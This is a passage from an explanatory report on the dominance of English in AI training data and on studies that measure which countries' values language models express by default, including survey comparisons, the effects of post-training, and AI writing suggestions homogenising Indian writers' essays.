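These figures are approximate. Burkert and colleagues warn that Common Crawl's language detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which would include Tamil. But the detector would have to miss about 99% of Tamil pages to explain the whole gap with Basque. The figures also count pages rather than words, so a long page counts the same as a short one. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares Common Crawl with a survey that counts websites instead of pages. In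 July 2026, English had 40.6% of the pages and 49.6% of the websites, while Arabic had about 0.6% of each.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. It later reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, a tiny addition to crawls of billions of pages.

The skew is larger in the datasets that people prepare for training. In late 2025, English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the data by volume on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). English accounted for 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages at the time and 18.5% of the world's speakers. Chinese-only datasets made up 1.0% of the volume, compared with 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers for Chinese. The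 true gap may be smaller, because another 35% of the volume was in multilingual datasets, which the comparison does not break down by language.

Some open collections are no more English than the web. *Infini-News* (2026), an archive of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, is about 37% English. FineWeb-2, a large open collection, covers 1,915 languages, but *DCAD-2000* (2025) places 1,794 of them in the lowest of its four categories for amount of data, so a model said to support a thousand languages may have been trained on very little text in most of them.

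### What developers disclose

Developers of commercial models publish much less about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades AI companies on what they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly graded companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, may explain part of the fall. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

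Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for its Claude 4 models. The sources listed are public web pages up to March 2025, data from other companies, contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated itself. This list doesn't show how much of the text was in any particular language, such as Tamil.

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not the percentage of each language in it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives protecting "language and cultural diversity" as one reason for the rule. The template has a field for the linguistic characteristics of the data, but providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their sources, and they report the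 amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. That week, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) looked for the summaries and judged most of those they found too vague to be useful (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Many providers named Common Crawl as a source without giving the version. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider whose summary the researchers could find.

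For estimating a model's language mix, knowing which version of Common Crawl a developer used matters less than knowing how the developer processed it. English's share of Common Crawl changed by only half a percentage point between March and July 2026, whereas a developer's filters could remove nearly all the text in a small language. Because developers of commercial models leave out these details, researchers usually estimate the language mix from public data. Burkert and colleagues provide some indirect support for this approach. They found that the quality of models' translations into a language closely tracks the logarithm of its Common Crawl share ($r = 0.86$). But developers may also put more effort into languages with more text, which would strengthen the correlation.

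### How sampling rules change the mix

A model need not read each language in proportion to the available text. Developers of multilingual models often show small languages more often than their size would imply, using a rule called temperature sampling. If a language $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the available text, its share of training is:

$$p_i=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

The developer chooses the temperature $T$. At $T=1$, each language keeps its original share. Higher temperatures bring the shares closer together, and they approach equality as $T$ grows without limit.

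Suppose a developer trains a model on only the English and Tamil pages in the March crawl, and all pages are the same length. English has about 838 times as much text. At $T=2$, the ratio in training falls to the square root of 838, or about 29 to 1:

| Temperature | English share of training (%) | Tamil share of training (%) | Times the model reads each Tamil page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
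| 2 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 20.6 | 173 |

The last column is based on a total amount of training equal to one pass through all the text. The developer has to repeat the Tamil pages because there are no others. A model that reads the same page about a Tamil wedding 28 times may remember it better, but it learns nothing about weddings beyond what is on the page. Sampling can therefore correct a language's share of training without making its text more varied.

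### Whose places and customs the text describes

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere's research lab, includes a Swahili question about which company publishes the Japanese literary magazine *Gunzo*. A model trained on the question and its answer would learn some Swahili and a fact about Japanese publishing, but nothing about how people live in Kenya or Tanzania.

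The researchers had a language model identify the places that cultural passages describe in CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages for pretraining. The percentages below are shares of each language's cultural passages that had a location tag:

| Language | Most common place | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States (18.1%) | India (8.3%) | United Kingdom (4.5%) |
| Arabic | Egypt (18.7%) | Saudi Arabia (10.8%) | Morocco (5.7%) |
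| Spanish | Spain (31.5%) | Mexico (13.5%) | Argentina (12.5%) |
| Portuguese | Brazil (74.1%) | Portugal (10.7%) | United States (1.3%) |
| Amharic | Ethiopia (73.4%) | Turkey (2.9%) | Eritrea (2.4%) |

Spain appears more than twice as often as Mexico in the Spanish text, although Mexico has more than twice as many people and the most Spanish speakers of any country. Adding Spanish pages in these proportions would teach a model more about Spain than about Mexico. Adding Amharic pages would mostly add material about Ethiopia. English text covers many places, and India appears second most often, so a model can also learn about Indian customs without reading any Indian language.

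A passage about a place doesn't necessarily express the views of people who live there. A British tourist's blog about Jaipur and a Jaipur resident's complaint about tourists would both count as text about India. Location tags record the subject of a text, not its writer, so they are better evidence of what a model could know about a country than of whose values it absorbs.

### Translated and machine-written text

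Language models now write some of the web's text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages, that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Programs that detect model-written text make mistakes, so the researchers estimated the error rates from labelled examples and from older pages, which must be mostly human writing, and corrected for them. They combined two detectors for English but used only one for other languages, because the second had caught just 15% of the model-written text in a multilingual test. The difference between English and other languages is therefore less certain than the English figure.

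If a model writes a page about weddings in Lagos, the page may reflect the model's existing associations more than those of anyone in Lagos. Later models that train on the page could learn the same associations. But the estimate also includes pages that people wrote and a model only edited, and these may still express their writers' views.

Sahu and colleagues point out that translating a dataset without adapting its content leaves its cultural mix unchanged. The French versions of British and American children's books in *BabyBabelLM* are an example. Sahu and colleagues created some of their own training data by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages without adapting them.

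### How much training data is about culture

*The Culture Funnel* mainly compares the cultural content of data from different stages of training. Sahu and colleagues used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, place and type of cultural content. An item counted as cultural if it involved a group's customs, shared attitudes, social behaviour or stereotypes, or made a more general cultural reference. For example, a question about suitable gifts for an Egyptian wedding counts, as does a sum about the cost of a wedding in rupees, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" does not.

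| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Languages | Cultural share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 80 | 64.99 |
| Dolci | Instruction tuning | 1.51 million | 114 | 12.06 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 64 | 17.89 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction tuning | 134,000 | 109 | 67.99 |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,010 | 11 | 50.30 |
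| ShareLM | Users' conversations with models | 2.91 million | 103 | 23.92 |

The researchers call the fall from CulturaX to OpenThoughts a "culture funnel". They say it happens mainly because later training concentrates on mathematics, code and science. Mathematics makes up 42% of Dolci and 89% of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample.

The change of subjects explains only part of the fall. Even among items about the humanities and arts, the cultural share drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each, about 26% of it would be cultural. If it kept its own mix of subjects but had CulturaX's cultural share within each, about 35% would be. By these calculations, the change of subjects accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the fall from 65% to 12%.

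A difference in how the researchers tagged the data could explain much of the rest. They tagged whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens in CulturaX, but only the users' prompts in the later datasets. A long web page is much more likely to mention a festival or a local dish than a one-line request is. Sahu and colleagues assume that a good answer to a cultural prompt will also be cultural, but an answer to a neutral prompt can be cultural too. A request for a wedding story names no culture, yet the answer might describe a white dress and a church. Tagging only prompts misses such cases, which are especially relevant to a model's default values.

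The decline is also not steady. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset, has a higher percentage of cultural items than Dolci, the instruction dataset. Sahu and colleagues write that the preference data contain even less cultural material, but this is true only of the number of items, about 11,000 in UltraFeedback and 182,000 in Dolci. The four datasets come from separate projects, so the sequence doesn't follow any one model through training. The cultural share doesn't have to be low after pretraining. The Aya Dataset, whose prompts were written by people from many countries, has a slightly higher share than CulturaX, even though the researchers tagged only Aya's prompts.

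The tagging model counted nearly all translation requests as cultural. For example, it tagged a request to translate "Final confrontation between the knight and crescent king" into Brazilian Portuguese as being about Brazil. Translation requests make up about 28% of the cultural items in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM combined, so the true cultural shares of these datasets may be lower than those in the table. Removing these requests would make the fall in cultural share from pretraining steeper.

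People often disagreed about the tags as well. For each of seven language groups, three annotators tagged 100 prompts from the Aya Dataset. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For culture, agreement between the annotators ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, and the model's agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement on places was much higher, at 0.85 or more between the model and the majority in every group except Korean.

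Random errors of this size could hardly turn 12% into 65%, but the tagging model may make different errors on long documents than on short prompts. The annotators saw only prompts, so their tags can't be used to check this. The contrast between web pages and mathematical reasoning data is probably real, since mathematics rarely involves cultural customs. The exact percentages and the smaller difference between Dolci and UltraFeedback are much less reliable.

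### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether datasets with more languages contain more cultural content. Starting with English, they added each dataset's other languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. As they did, the number of different places in the cultural items kept rising, but the cultural share of the dataset soon stopped increasing.

These results are compatible because one figure measures the share of items that are cultural and the other measures how many countries those items describe. Suppose an English dataset has 100 items, of which 60 are cultural and describe five countries. Adding 100 Amharic items, 60 of them cultural and mostly about Ethiopia, might raise the number of countries to six while the cultural share stays at 60%. The model would still have more to learn from, so an unchanged share doesn't mean that adding the language was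 useless.

Coverage can remain unbalanced even as the number of places rises, because a country that appears once adds as much to the count as one that appears 10,000 times. Sahu and colleagues found that a few places dominate the cultural items in both CulturaX and Dolci, with India first in each. India's rank in CulturaX may be partly due to the sampling method. The researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, which favored countries with many written languages. English made up only about 12% of the sample, far below its share of the web, so the 65% cultural share describes this sample more than the text a model would normally be trained on.

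### Training with cultural tags

The researchers used their tags to train small models with 3.35 billion parameters. They first continued training Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model, on only the cultural 15% of their translated version of Dolci. This barely helped. The model's score on NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, rose by 0.2 points. Its score on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries, fell by 0.8, and its mathematics score fell by 5.0.

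In a second experiment, the researchers trained two copies of an unfinished version of the model on all the translated data. For one copy, they added tags for subject, task, culture and place to the prompts and to the start of each answer. They randomly left many tags out so that the model would learn to infer them.

| Accuracy (%) | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 65.4 | 73.4 |
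| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 47.2 |

The tags improved judgements about norms and stereotypes but not cultural knowledge. This is plausible because both copies trained on the same prompts and answers, and a "Korea" tag adds no facts about Korea, though it could help a model use what it has already learned. NormAd tests whether a model recognises a country's norms, not whether its own answers reflect them.

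The gain on NormAd reversed when the researchers had the models reason step by step before answering. The model trained with tags then scored 64.7% on the multilingual prompts and 66.9% on the English ones, compared with 68.6% and 70.6% for the model trained without tags. This may be because writing tags before an answer already involves some brief reasoning about the country and the situation, which would help less when both models reason at length. Each score comes from a single run, so repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of the gain or the reversal is due to chance.

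## Whose values models express by default

A few languages dominate the text that models learn from. To test whether models' values lean towards those of the people who write in these languages, researchers give models questions from international surveys and compare their answers with those of people in many countries.

### Comparing a model with a population

Researchers first choose questions on which countries disagree, since a question that everyone answers alike can't show whom a model resembles. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used one about how important God is in the respondent's life. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answer is 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. Questions about homosexuality and abortion also divide countries, but Czolgowski and Iyasele thought some models might refuse to answer them.

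The researcher then needs a distribution of answers from the model to compare with each country's. Czolgowski and Iyasele put the same question to a model 100 times, with some randomness in its output, and counted the replies. Researchers can also measure the probability that a model assigns to each option, or ask it what percentage of a population would choose each one. Asking for percentages tests the model's knowledge of people more than how it would answer itself.

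The final step is to compute a distance. Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should live near their parents, with these invented results:

| Answer (%) | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly agree | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Agree | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 3. Disagree | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 5 | 30 | 10 |

Many studies use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or earlier, and there are $K$ options, the distance is:

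$$\hat W=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. For Country A, the three differences are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05, so the distance is 1.05/3, or 0.35. For Country B, they are 0.10, 0 and 0.20, so the distance is 0.10 and the model is much closer to Country B.

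Comparing averages would have overstated how closely the model matches Country B. The average answer is 2.9 in Country B and 2.8 for the model, but 40% of people in Country B chose one of the two extreme answers, while the model did so in 10% of its replies.

### Five GPT models on a map of values

The best-known comparison is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). It compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories in the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The models are now out of date, but later studies still use the method.

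Tao and colleagues used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which scores each country on two scales, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. According to the list of questions in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), people score towards survival if they put security first, distrust others, would not sign a petition, are not very happy and think homosexuality is never justifiable. They score towards tradition if God is very important to them, they think abortion is never justifiable, and they would rather children learned obedience and faith than independence.

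A statistical method called principal component analysis weights the ten answers so that the two scores capture as much of the variation between countries as possible. The distance between a model at $(x_m, y_m)$ and a country at $(x_c, y_c)$ is then the length of a straight line on the map:

$$d=\sqrt{(x_m-x_c)^2+(y_m-y_c)^2}$$

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's values were closest to those of Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from those of Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on traditional versus secular values, with no clear trend from older models to newer ones.

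The prompt described each model as "an average human being", or something similar. Most human beings live in Asia and Africa, so a model that followed this instruction accurately would not have given answers close to Finland's. The result may therefore reflect a mistaken idea of the average person as well as the model's default values.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to the survey for 71% of countries, but it had the opposite effect for some that the model had already matched well:

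| Distance from GPT-4o | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

The result for Jordan shows that a model's default answers can differ greatly from others it can produce. GPT-4o had learned enough to answer these ten questions much as Jordanians do, but it did so only when the prompt mentioned Jordan.

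### Newer models

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, including three sizes of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Falling in the self-expression half of the map is a weaker result than resembling Finland, because that half also includes countries such as Uruguay. The models were also far apart within it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at (1.28, 0.39) and GPT-4o-mini at (6.05, −1.72), a distance of about 5.2. That is more than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study, which used nearly the same map. So the models all lean toward self-expression values, but they don't all express a single set of "AI values".

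Other tests of recent models also find a cultural lean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on individualism and collectivism. Their answers were most individualist when the prompt was in English and named no country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all 20 countries it covered clustered near a moderate global average and matched the United States best.

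Which country's values a model seems closest to also depends on the question. When Johnson asked PaLM, a 2022 Google model, about having homosexual neighbours, its answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. A study that used only this question would have reached the opposite conclusion from Tao and colleagues.

### Wording, forced choices and noise

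A person who values obedience will probably still value it if the survey lists the answers in reverse order. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the same is true of models. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the models replied with a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

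Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose which of two groups to save. Khan and colleagues instead asked it to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales, one with a neutral option and one without. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when it could.

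GPT-4o could still have such a bias, because a model trained to avoid offensive statements would choose the neutral option whether or not it was biased. Forcing the model to choose could reveal a tendency that also affects its other output, or create a preference that appears nowhere else. Only tests on other tasks could show which.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much such instability matters for the cultural map. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated how much the answers varied between repeated runs ($\sigma_{\text{seed}}$) and between 30 versions of the instructions ($\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$). They compared the sum with how much the models' average answers differed from one another ($\sigma_{\text{culture}}$):

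$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

This noise-to-signal ratio is 1.2 if a model's answers vary by 0.5 between runs and by 0.7 between wordings, while the models differ from one another by 1.0. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs of models and questions that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on homosexuality were among the least stable. Its answer to the first wording differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29, though mostly by small amounts.

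This ratio is a good test of whether two models really differ, but a poor test of whether models lean towards the West, because its denominator is the spread between models rather than between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Dutch-sounding answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the models' distance from Jordan was large and stable. The lean is better judged by how far a model moves on the map when the tone of the instructions changes from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 units, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. For some models, an exact position on the map can therefore mean very little. The shared direction of the lean is better supported, because it appeared in all ten models under neutral wording.

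Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under any wording, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so leaving out the models that refuse them may bias a comparison.

Even stable answers might not predict what a model does in other tasks. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys correlate with their behaviour, but that models' answers may not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, cite two studies that found gaps between models' stated values and their behaviour, one in social scenarios and one in moral dilemmas. Practical tasks are also sensitive to wording. Khan and colleagues rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values and had models choose between them.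 On a scale from −1 to 1, preferences between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook shifted by 0.77 when the model had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating.

### Does English text cause the lean?

Researchers often attribute the lean to training data. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. English text dominates the training data.
2. English text expresses particular values more than others.
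3. Models reproduce the values that dominate their training data.
4. Therefore, models lean towards the values in English text.

The first premise is well supported for public web data, and it would be surprising if it were false for most commercial models.

The second premise is less certain. People write in English in Lagos and Delhi as well as London, and those who write most online are not typical of their countries. The premise also fits poorly with the countries GPT-4o resembled most, which include Finland and Andorra, where English is not the main language. If the model had simply absorbed the views of the largest English-speaking country, it should have most resembled the United States, where religion matters much more to people than it does in most of northern Europe. It is plausible that people who write a lot of English online are more secular and liberal than Americans in general,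 which could explain the difference, but testing this would require a survey of those writers.

The third premise is roughly what one would expect of a pretrained model, which learns to continue text in proportion to how often people write each continuation. Even when one view dominates, such a model should still reproduce minority views about as often as they appear in similar text. A chat assistant that gives the same answer nearly every time must have become more uniform in some other way, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

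Post-training could also produce the lean. Developers write guidelines on how a model should treat contested subjects and train it on people's judgements of which answers are better. A guideline against demeaning gay people would probably move a model's answer about homosexuality towards the typical Dutch answer, whatever text it was trained on. If most people who rank the answers are educated and Western, their preferences could have a similar effect. Tao and colleagues consider such causes alongside skewed data and the English wording of their questions. The average distance between the model and the 107 countries rose from 2.39 for GPT-3 to 3.35 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, then fell to 2.69 for GPT-4. These figures only hint at an effect of post-training, because the models differ in other ways too.

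#### Before and after post-training

A cleaner test compares one model at several stages of its training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and three stages of Tulu 3, a chat model that other developers made from it. Each model received short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the people's answers:

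$$\sigma_r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. The Western group was Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
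|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The pretrained model's answers had a similar spread for the two groups. Instruction tuning reduced the spread for both, but much more outside the West, and the later stages hardly changed this. The skew in the pretraining data can't explain the gap by itself, because the gap was absent when pretraining ended. The skew could still have contributed if the model had learned less about Nigerians, and its answers about them became more stereotyped once instruction tuning made its answers more uniform.

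One survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o predicted 1 for every respondent in every country where the question was asked, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Nearly everyone would want a chat assistant to condemn wife-beating, but a model that always gives that answer is a poor guide to what Kenyans think. Judging such a model by how closely its answers match a population's would count a deliberate and defensible choice by its developers as an error.

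Ziaei's experiment is a limited test of the argument about English text. It measures the spread of answers, not which country they resemble on average, so a pretrained model could show no gap in spread and still lean towards Western views. The models were also answering as particular people, so their answers were not defaults. The pretrained model's wide spread may partly be noise, since always predicting the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, higher than the score at any of the four stages.

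Post-training can make models more or less individualist, depending on the model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several models on conflicts between a cultural norm and someone's personal preference. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to side with the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm. Developers' choices therefore seem to matter.

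#### Models made in different countries

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models with the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and telling them to answer as a Chinese person reduced this tendency only slightly. This counts against the idea that a model simply takes on the values of its makers' country. If the values of developers and their annotators were the main cause, Chinese models should resemble Chinese people more than American models do.

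Nguyen and Ahmad treat the Qwen models' position as evidence against the training-data explanation because the models learned from a great deal of Chinese. We can't draw that conclusion without knowing how much English they also learned from. Their position would fit the argument from English text if Chinese developers also train on a lot of English. But those developers might also use post-training data or guidelines similar to those of American companies.

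By contrast, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* found that Qwen closely matched Chinese values when it answered in Chinese. The study used psychologist Geert Hofstede's scales, which compare national cultures on dimensions such as acceptance of unequal rank. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, was close to the American models on that dimension and scored highest of all the models on indulgence. The two studies used different questions, so both could be right about what they measured.

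Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models from three countries on the question about God. They described 63 types of people to each model, by country, sex, age and education, and measured the distance between its answers and those of real people of each type. Because the latest wave of the World Values Survey has no Polish data, Slovakia stood in for Poland:

| Average distance from people in | Bielik (Poland) | Gemma 3 (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
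|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its own country, and Qwen, the Chinese model, did worst on China. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for Chinese people, although 52% of the Chinese respondents had answered 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that human raters preferred moderately religious answers because they seemed safer and more respectful, and that training on these ratings produced the error. They did not test this by comparing Qwen with its pretrained version. Qwen was also the smallest of the three models, with four billion parameters against 11 and 12 billion, so it may just have been worse at using the descriptions.

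The paper's description of Gemma's answers conflicts with the Wasserstein distance it reports, 0.199, so one of them must be wrong. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, including Chinese people. But the distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, and 7 differs from China's average of 2.8 by about 0.47 of the scale. The result for Qwen doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single question.

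Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* that Chinese models generally beat American ones on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry. But a Chinese model that does better on these questions may still give American answers to questions about values.

Pretraining data is a plausible but unproven explanation for the values models express by default, and post-training clearly changes how they answer. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to pretrain models on different mixes of languages and give them all the same post-training, then vary the post-training while keeping the mix fixed.

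### How AI suggestions changed Indian writers' essays

The lean in models' survey answers matters more if it also affects people who never ask a model about values. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested for such an effect with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key.

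The researchers converted the texts into vectors and compared Indian and American texts on the same subject. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 when both groups had them. To measure how much each group's style shifted, they compared the texts one group wrote with suggestions to those the other wrote without them. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

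Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty. The tests treat the 2,784 comparisons between unaided texts as independent, but the texts come from only 53 people and each appears in many pairs. Some of the change was a general loss of variety, because suggestions made writers in both countries more like others from their own country. Still, if GPT-4o had pushed everyone towards a style equally distant from both countries, the effect on the two groups should have been about the same.

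The requests for leave showed the largest change, even though they gave writers little reason to mention Indian food or festivals. The researchers trained a simple program to tell from a text's vector whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 82.9% of the time for requests written without suggestions and 60% of the time for requests written with them, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". The convergence doesn't seem to result from suggestions correcting the Indians' grammar, since they reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

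The content of the Indians' essays also changed. Without suggestions, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but GPT-4o had supplied phrases about family gatherings, "joyous celebrations" and warmth that would suit almost any holiday. The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a favourite festival and always pizza or sushi for a favourite food. Most participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

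## How a model's values change with the language of the question

Tao and colleagues questioned GPT-4o in English and found that its default values were close to Finland's. The same questions in Arabic or Hindi might get different answers. Suppose a model rates the importance of obeying one's parents at 4 out of 10 in English and at 7 in Hindi. The model may have learned Indian values from Hindi text, but the difference could also have other causes.

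### Three explanations

The model may be expressing local values, which it learned from what Hindi speakers write. The translation may have changed the question, for example if the translator chose a Hindi word closer to "respect" than to "obey". Or the model may be less reliable in Hindi, so that it misreads the question or picks an option more or less arbitrarily. These explanations predict different results:

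| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Local values | Answers move towards those of the language's speakers on many questions, and a second translation gives the same result |
| Translation | The difference shrinks with another translation, and bilingual people show it too |
| Reliability | Answers vary more between runs and wordings, match nobody's views consistently, and the model also does worse on tasks with a correct answer |

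More than one can be true at once. A study that shows only that answers differ between languages can't tell them apart.

### How people answer in two languages

People's answers also depend on the language of the questionnaire. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, tested this with 3,419 students in 24 countries, none of them mainly English-speaking. Half the students in each country received a questionnaire in English and half received it in their own language. For each of 68 questions, Harzing computed a statistic that compares the variation between countries with the variation within them:

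$$F=\frac{\text{variation between countries}}{\text{variation within countries}}$$

The countries differed more in the native-language version on 64 of the 68 questions, and the gap between versions was statistically significant for 58 of these. For the statement "People who rely on themselves will be successful", $F$ fell from 22.6 in the students' own languages to 7.7 in English. Across the 42 questions about cultural values, the average $F$ fell from 10.4 to 5.9.

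Cultural accommodation is the theory that people unconsciously adapt their answers to the culture they associate with a language. But Harzing also asked students why they chose their optional courses, expecting language to make little difference, and the average $F$ for those eight questions was still about a third lower in English (8.1, compared with 11.9). Accommodation to English-speaking values is unlikely to explain why there were fewer national differences in reasons such as liking the lecturer.

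Another study by Harzing suggests that part of the effect comes from how people use a rating scale. Respondents chose middle options more often in English and extreme ones more often in their own language, and these habits also varied between countries. National differences can shrink without any change in values if answers move towards the middle more in some countries than in others. If everyone's answers moved in the same proportion, $F$ would stay the same.

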